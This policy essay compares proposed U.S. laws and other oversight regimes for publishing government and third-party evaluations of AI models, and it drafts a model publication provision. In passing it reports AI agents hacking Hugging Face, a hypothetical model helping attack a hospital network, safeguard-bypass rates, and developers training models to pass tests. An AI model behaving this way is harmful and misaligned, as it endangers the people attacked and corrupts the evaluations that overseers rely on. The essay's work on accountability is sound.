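The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place the heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

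The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Because the government would have the original, it could detect any changes the developer later had made. The bill does not forbid the verifier from showing the developer an earlier draft, but the verifier would have to certify that the final report omits nothing material. The report would also have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access.

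The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may cut passages only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- its own "risk-prevention mechanisms"
- public safety
- national security
- personal privacy

It must describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal. METR's contract with OpenAI let the company cut almost anything non-public, so this requirement would be a large improvement.

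The bill's weak point is the phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms". A verifier might find that a model's filter for dangerous biological questions failed in 30 of 100 attempts. Because the filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, the developer could try to remove that finding entirely. The words "reasonably necessary" should allow the developer to hide how the attacks worked but not how often they succeeded. The bill would be safer if it stated that distinction explicitly.

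The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could challenge an excessive redaction. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction complied with the Act. If the developer published on the last permitted day, that decision might come 60 days after the developer received the report. A developer that broke the publication rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

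State attorneys general could sue to enforce those rules, which is a useful protection because they do not work for the President. The Under Secretary, who answers to the President through the Commerce Secretary, would rule on the disputed redactions. Journalists could not ask for a review, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

The verifiers' independence is less certain, because developers would hire them and a verifier might hope to keep a large customer. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report from GAO on whether the verifiers are independent enough. It also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. That protection would not obviously cover a developer's claim that a verifier had disclosed secrets, which is closer to the threat that stopped Betty Dong's thyroid paper.

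Developers below the highest threshold would face a simpler yearly audit if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They too would have to publish the report with redactions. One provision gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report, which is inconsistent with another that requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

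| Bill | Introduced in 2026 | Who examines models or developers | Rules on publishing findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | June | US centre | Director may publish; company must consent to release of what it supplied |
| H.R. 8516 | April | US centre | No specific rule on evaluations |
| S. 3952 | February | US centre | Centre's functions include publishing tools and guidance, not test results |
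| FRONTIER Act | July | Private verifiers and auditors | Developer must publish the report, with justified redactions |

If Congress passed both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, the public would have a right to some version of a private verifier's report but not to the government's own evaluation. The government might have tested the same model more thoroughly, using classified knowledge that no private verifier had.

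### The case for confidentiality

Supporters of a consent rule can argue that companies will not volunteer their models without it. A developer has to consider what might leak before lending an unreleased model, and a promise written into law is more reliable than one an official can withdraw. If developers sent weaker versions or refused to take part, even the centre's private reports to officials would be less informative.

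The argument is weaker for scores than for model weights or training methods, and developers have kept giving UK AISI access despite its reports on named models. H.R. 9363 would remove another reason to refuse access, since no government could use the supplied information to regulate the company. The centre would probably lose little access under a narrower consent rule, but nobody can be sure before trying it.

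The promise would also be hard to take back. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after becoming law, and the substitute does not specify what would then happen to information companies had supplied in confidence. If the government later disclosed a company's trade secrets, the company could seek compensation on the same ground as Monsanto.

Public criticism of the larger Great American AI Act draft has focused on matters other than who controls publication. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, labour groups and some Democrats opposed its limits on state laws, while some Republicans thought regulation could hold back innovation. Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The committee that approved H.R. 9363 unanimously may not have thought much about who controls publication.

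### The end of the current Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. As of mid-November, the latest action on H.R. 9363 was still the committee vote of 25 June, according to the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The full House had not voted on the bill.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and the committees will have to start over. The 29–0 vote will then have no legal effect, though it may help persuade the new committee. Leaders could still add one of the bills to a larger measure in December. The AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed this way, as part of the annual defence bill for 2021.

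Interest in new legislation was growing as the session ended. On 19 November a group of House members launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation, citing the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills and to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress after security incidents. George Whitesides, one of its three chairs, wrote the amendment to H.R. 9363 on AI systems that do AI research. If the sponsors reintroduce that bill, caucus members will have another chance to change "may" to "shall" in its text.

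## How the cases compare, and what a publication clause would have to say

If Congress changed "may" to "shall" in H.R. 9363, the US centre would have a duty to publish, but without a deadline that duty might achieve little. In Britain, under *Border and immigration inspectorate*, the part of the UK Borders Act 2007 that governs the immigration inspector, the Home Secretary "shall lay before Parliament" the inspector's reports. The exceptions are unusually narrow, since the Home Secretary may omit material only if publishing it would be undesirable for national security or might endanger someone. But the clause sets no deadline, which helps to explain why the Home Office was holding 15 unpublished reports in February 2024.

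### The cases side by side

The table compares the inspector with the other arrangements. The last two rows describe contracts under which outside researchers tested a company's product.

| Case | Power or duty to publish | Who writes the final text | Subject's chance to comment | Grounds for redaction | Deadline | Who can halt publication | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
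| US centre | Power, no statute | Centre | Unknown, agreements secret | Trade secret law; agreements unknown | None | Commerce Department, White House, perhaps developers | No |
| UK AISI | Power, no statute | Institute | No published rule | Proprietary, "sensitive", national security | None | Ministers, perhaps developers | No |
| EU AI Office, on models | No explicit power or duty | Commission | 21 days, only if a fine may follow | Trade secrets, security, open investigations and others | None | Commission | Yes, with fines |
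| Bank stress tests | Duty | Federal Reserve | Can ask for reconsideration | None listed, but only a summary is due | 30 June | Nobody, unless Congress changes the law | Yes |
| US accident reports | Duty | Safety Board | Written submissions by a set date | Trade secrets, unless safety requires disclosure | None, but must explain delay after two years | Nobody outside the Board | Yes |
| GAO audits | Duty to do audits Congress requests | GAO | Usually up to 30 days | Classified and confidential records | None | Nobody in the executive branch | Yes, from agencies |
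| NAO audits | Power | Auditor general | Facts checked, no fixed period | Auditor general decides | None | Auditor general | Yes, from public bodies |
| Immigration inspector | Duty on the minister | Inspector | Factual check | National security, personal safety | None | Minister, by delay | No company involved |
| US product warnings | Power | Safety agency | 15 days, plus 5 if disputed | Inaccuracy or unfairness | None | A court | Yes |
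| Synthroid study | Only with company's consent | Researchers | No time limit | Any | None | Company | No |
| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol | Only with OpenAI's approval | METR | Review before approval | Any non-public information | None | OpenAI | No |

### Which features go together

The Federal Reserve and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must publish findings about companies and can force them to supply evidence. None of these cases combines a duty to publish with access that a company is free to refuse, so imposing that duty on UK AISI or the US centre would be untested.

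A duty to publish matters less when nobody can order the evaluator to stay silent. The NAO has only a power to report, but ministers cannot stop its head, the auditor general, from using it. The US centre is much less independent. The House text of H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make it a separate agency, but only within the Commerce Department. If the centre's head will still answer to the Commerce Secretary, the law needs to make publication compulsory.

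Agencies with fixed comment periods often publish the replies they receive. The product safety agency had to print Peloton's objection to its warning, and GAO prints bank regulators' comments on its audits. When the discussion is private and has no fixed end, readers usually can't tell what it changed, as with the 2009 stress tests and the NAO's talks with departments.

A factual check can also be separate from the decision to publish. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) went to the Home Office for a factual check on 16 March, and only afterwards to the Home Secretary. This gives officials a chance to correct errors, but it doesn't stop a minister from delaying the report.

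### Where the likeness to AI testing fails

Findings about AI models go out of date much faster than most audit findings. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a report on a closed model comes out six months late, anyone may already be able to download a model with the abilities it describes.

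A foreign government can also obstruct evaluations, a risk that none of the older regimes faces to the same degree. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico story that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head is also said to have helped halt the US centre's reports. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British law on publication would not have helped, because UK AISI had nothing to publish.

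A publication law for AI also has to make the tests themselves visible, because the public may never hear of them otherwise.

### A model provision

The following rules are written for a government evaluator in either country. "Minister" would mean the Commerce Secretary in the United States.

> 1. The evaluator must publish a report on every model it tests. The report must name the model and give the main scores, the number of trials, the conclusions and the limits of the test.
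> 2. The report is due on the day the developer releases the model or 30 days after testing ends, whichever is later. Every month the evaluator must publish a list of the released models it has tested.
> 3. The developer has 14 days to comment on a draft. Failure to reply does not delay publication.
> 4. The evaluator decides the final text. It must print the developer's reply beside the relevant finding. It must also disclose and explain any significant change that it made at the request of an outsider, including a minister.
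> 5. The evaluator may remove details that would reveal a trade secret the developer supplied and marked, a working method of causing serious harm, or classified information. It may not remove a main score or conclusion. It must publish the reason for each removal and name the official responsible.
> 6. On the day it finishes a report, the evaluator must send the complete version to the chair and the senior opposition member of a committee of the legislature. It does not need a minister's permission.
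> 7. Only the minister may order the evaluator to withhold more than rule 5 allows. The order must be in writing, must be based on classified information or a danger of serious harm, and may last at most 60 days. The evaluator must announce it the same day. The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge who has read the full report confirms it.
> 8. No official may promise a developer more secrecy than these rules allow.

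Rule 1 copies the Federal Reserve's duty but specifies the contents in the statute, to prevent a general description like the one the Fed published in 2011. Rule 2 sets a deadline, which the immigration inspector's law lacks. The monthly list comes from section 719 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, which requires GAO to post a list of each month's reports on its website. An AI evaluator would have to list its tests instead, because a list of reports would not show that a test's report was missing.

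If a developer never released the model, the report would never become due, but the committee would still receive it under rule 6. This matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months. The compromise would protect the developer's plans while letting at least two legislators ask what the company was doing with the model.

The comment period in rule 3 is a response to the Synthroid case, in which Boots spent four years sending objections. GAO already does not let an agency's silence delay a report. Fourteen days is short, but the developer knows its own model and would often have seen some results during testing. Similarly, the Fed's rule on eCFR requires it to tell banks the expected publication date at least 14 days ahead.

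Rule 4 combines GAO's practice of explaining significant changes with the NTSB's public submissions. *Proposed findings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a party that makes such a submission after an NTSB hearing to send it to the other parties, who can dispute it. An AI developer usually has no opposing party to dispute its reply, so printing the reply next to the evidence is more useful than filing it separately.

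The trade secret ground in rule 5 covers only marked material that the developer supplied, since *Monsanto* depended on what the government had promised about marked data. The NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Part 831* (2022), similarly require a company to mark every page it considers confidential. The NTSB may still disclose marked information if doing so is necessary to support a key finding and it gives at least ten days' notice. That exception is valuable to the Board, which can subpoena the documents anyway, but it would be risky to copy for voluntary AI tests because a developer could stop handing over documents.

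Under rule 6, the executive branch could not keep a finding entirely to itself. The rule extends the NTSB's right to send testimony straight to Congress, and it includes the senior opposition member, as the Consumer Product Safety Act does for some company reports.

The reported White House order of June 2026 is the reason for rule 7. Officials neither published nor confirmed it, so nobody could challenge its reasons. Under the rule, a minister who feared a real danger could still act within a day. An American judge might be reluctant to overrule the President about classified information, but requiring the minister to sign and defend the order should discourage at least the weakest claims.

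Rule 8 prevents an agreement from undoing the other seven, as Betty Dong's contract did to her university's rules on publication.

### One failed test under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer lends an evaluator an unreleased model. In 50 trials, the evaluator asks the model to help attack a hospital's computer network. The model should refuse, but it gives usable help in 31. Testing ends on 1 March. The developer receives a draft report on 8 March and plans to release the model on 10 April.

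The developer raises three objections before the 22 March deadline. It alleges a factual error, because the evaluator's script had switched off a safety filter in two of the failed trials. It says that a paragraph on the filter's design reveals a trade secret, and that the report prints the exact requests that got past the filter. It also asks the evaluator to drop the failure rate, which it calls commercially sensitive.

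The evaluator checks its logs and finds that the developer is right about the script. It excludes both trials, which leaves 29 failures in 48. The failure rate falls from 62% to about 60%. The paragraph on the filter came from a document that the developer had marked, so the evaluator removes it, along with the wording of the successful requests. It keeps the failure rate. On 10 April, under the model provision, the public would read this:

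> The model gave usable help with an attack on a hospital network in 29 of 48 valid trials. The evaluator first counted 31 failures in 50 trials, but excluded two of them after the developer showed that a test script had switched off a filter. The evaluator removed a description of the filter (trade secret) and the wording of the successful requests (method of causing harm), and the head of testing approved both removals. The developer replied that the public service also monitors accounts for misuse, which this test did not measure.

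If the developer brought the release forward to 15 March, the report would be due on 31 March, 16 days after launch. If the minister thought publishing even the failure rate would invite attacks before the developer could repair the filter, the minister could order the evaluator on 10 April to withhold that rate until 9 June. The public would learn of the order on 10 April, and a judge would have until 24 April to confirm it.

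The same facts would lead to very different results under the existing arrangements:

| Rules | What the public would read on 10 April | What it might read later |
|---|---|---|
| Model provision | The report above | Dated corrections, or findings released after an order ends |
| US centre | Probably nothing from the centre; perhaps a line in the developer's system card | Perhaps the score, as a yardstick in a report on a Chinese model |
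| UK AISI | Perhaps a report on the model, a line in the system card, or nothing | Perhaps a pooled finding that names no developer |
| EU AI Act | Probably nothing | Perhaps a decision, if the Commission fines the developer |

The prediction for the US centre is based on its record of publishing no separate report on an American model since 2024. Its secret agreement with the developer would determine how the objections were handled, and readers would not learn that the count had changed from 31 to 29.

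UK AISI can publish quickly, as its first report on Claude Mythos Preview showed. Its policy lets it withhold the paragraph on the filter as proprietary and the requests as "sensitive", but the policy doesn't define "sensitive", so someone could also use that word to withhold the failure rate. If the White House made another request like the one in September, UK AISI might not have the model by 10 April.

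The EU's AI Office would probably start later, once the model was on the market. If the evaluation led to proceedings for a fine, there would be a procedure for settling the dispute over the filter. If the developer repaired the filter and the Commission took no further action, the public might never hear of the 31 failures.

### What an agreement could contain without a new law

A developer and an evaluator could already write most of rules 1 to 5 into an access agreement, including the contents of the report, the deadline, the comment period, the printed reply and the grounds for redaction. An agreement has one advantage over a statute, because a developer that consents in advance to publication of the scores can hardly complain later that they were confidential. The evaluator could also publish the agreement so that outsiders know its terms.

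An agreement could borrow another NTSB rule without burdening the evaluator. Under Part 831, a company that takes part in an investigation must tell the Board about any internal review it carries out because of the accident, and hand over the findings. When METR examined the agents that had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI excluded its own investigation from METR's review. A similar clause would have let METR compare OpenAI's findings with the transcripts.

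The other rules need more than a contract. A minister could promise to send every complete report to a committee, and could adopt rule 8 as policy by publishing standard terms and forbidding officials to offer weaker ones, but the next minister could drop both. The 14-day review by a judge requires legislation, as does a duty that survives a change of government. A contract would therefore give reasonable protection against the developer but very little against the White House or Downing Street.

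### Would developers refuse access?

They might, and private testing has real benefits that a badly designed law could destroy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations. The public could be worse off if publishing a failure rate meant that nobody found the next faulty filter before launch.

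But secrecy does not guarantee access either. UK AISI had no duty to publish in September 2026, and both companies reportedly agreed to keep it waiting anyway. Kelly notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The episode is not evidence of how developers would react to a publication duty, since the reported reason for the delay was the American government's wish to go first.

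Governments can also pressure developers without compelling them. They could name developers that refused a test, as Greg Clark proposed in 2024, or decline to buy a model for public services until an evaluator had reported on it. These measures would put more pressure on companies that sell widely to governments than on others.

Legislatures should introduce the duty in stages. The first stage would cover open-weight models, tests of released models through ordinary customer access, and tests that a government can compel, because the developer can't retaliate in these cases by withholding the model. For voluntary tests before release, evaluators could start by offering the agreement terms and seeing which developers sign. If most accept, a legislature could make the terms compulsory with much less risk. If most refuse, that would be a good argument for compelling access first.

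### Bland reports and easy tests

An evaluator that must publish everything may write vaguely to avoid trouble. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report already contains some vague wording. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some method of bypassing its safeguards, and the level of protection varied across companies. The time needed to find a working method had generally risen from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold improvement. Nothing suggests that the institute chose this wording to avoid an argument, but an evaluator that wanted to avoid one could write the same way.

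Rule 1 limits vagueness by requiring scores and the number of trials. An evaluator can surround "29 of 48" with vague wording, but readers can still see the number. They could also tell if the tests were too easy, because nearly every model would pass.

It is harder to stop an evaluator from leaving out a test that it expects to cause a dispute. The evaluator could publish the types of test it plans to run once a year, before it knows which models it will receive, and then explain any that it skips, as the NTSB must for accidents that it should have investigated but did not. An evaluator could still leave contentious tests out of its plan, and a statute cannot make officials want to include them. The committee that receives the complete reports might notice the omission, especially if it takes advice from researchers who do not work for developers.

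### Training a model to pass

A published report could help a developer train its next model for the test, just as banks might adjust their loans to suit the Fed's models. This risk is real if the report prints the questions. The risk is much smaller under the model provision, which requires scores and conclusions and lets the evaluator remove any request that works as a method of attack. To protect harmless questions too, a legislature could add secure test material to the list in rule 5.

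Even if the questions are kept from the public, the evaluator would also have to share at least some of them privately with the developer. The developer can't repair the filter in the example without knowing which requests got past it. The main effect of publication is that competitors learn where the model failed, which does some good if they respond by checking their own filters.

Evaluators therefore need to replace their questions whether or not they publish. They could check whether a developer had trained on the test by mixing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If the next model failed 2 of 50 old questions and 28 of 50 new ones, the developer had probably corrected its answers to the old questions without fixing the underlying weakness. New questions make it harder to compare models over several years, so the evaluator would want to keep one set that it never shared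 with anyone, including the developer. If a closed model runs on the developer's own computers, keeping that set secret would require the developer to switch off its logs during the test, which the European Commission can already demand.
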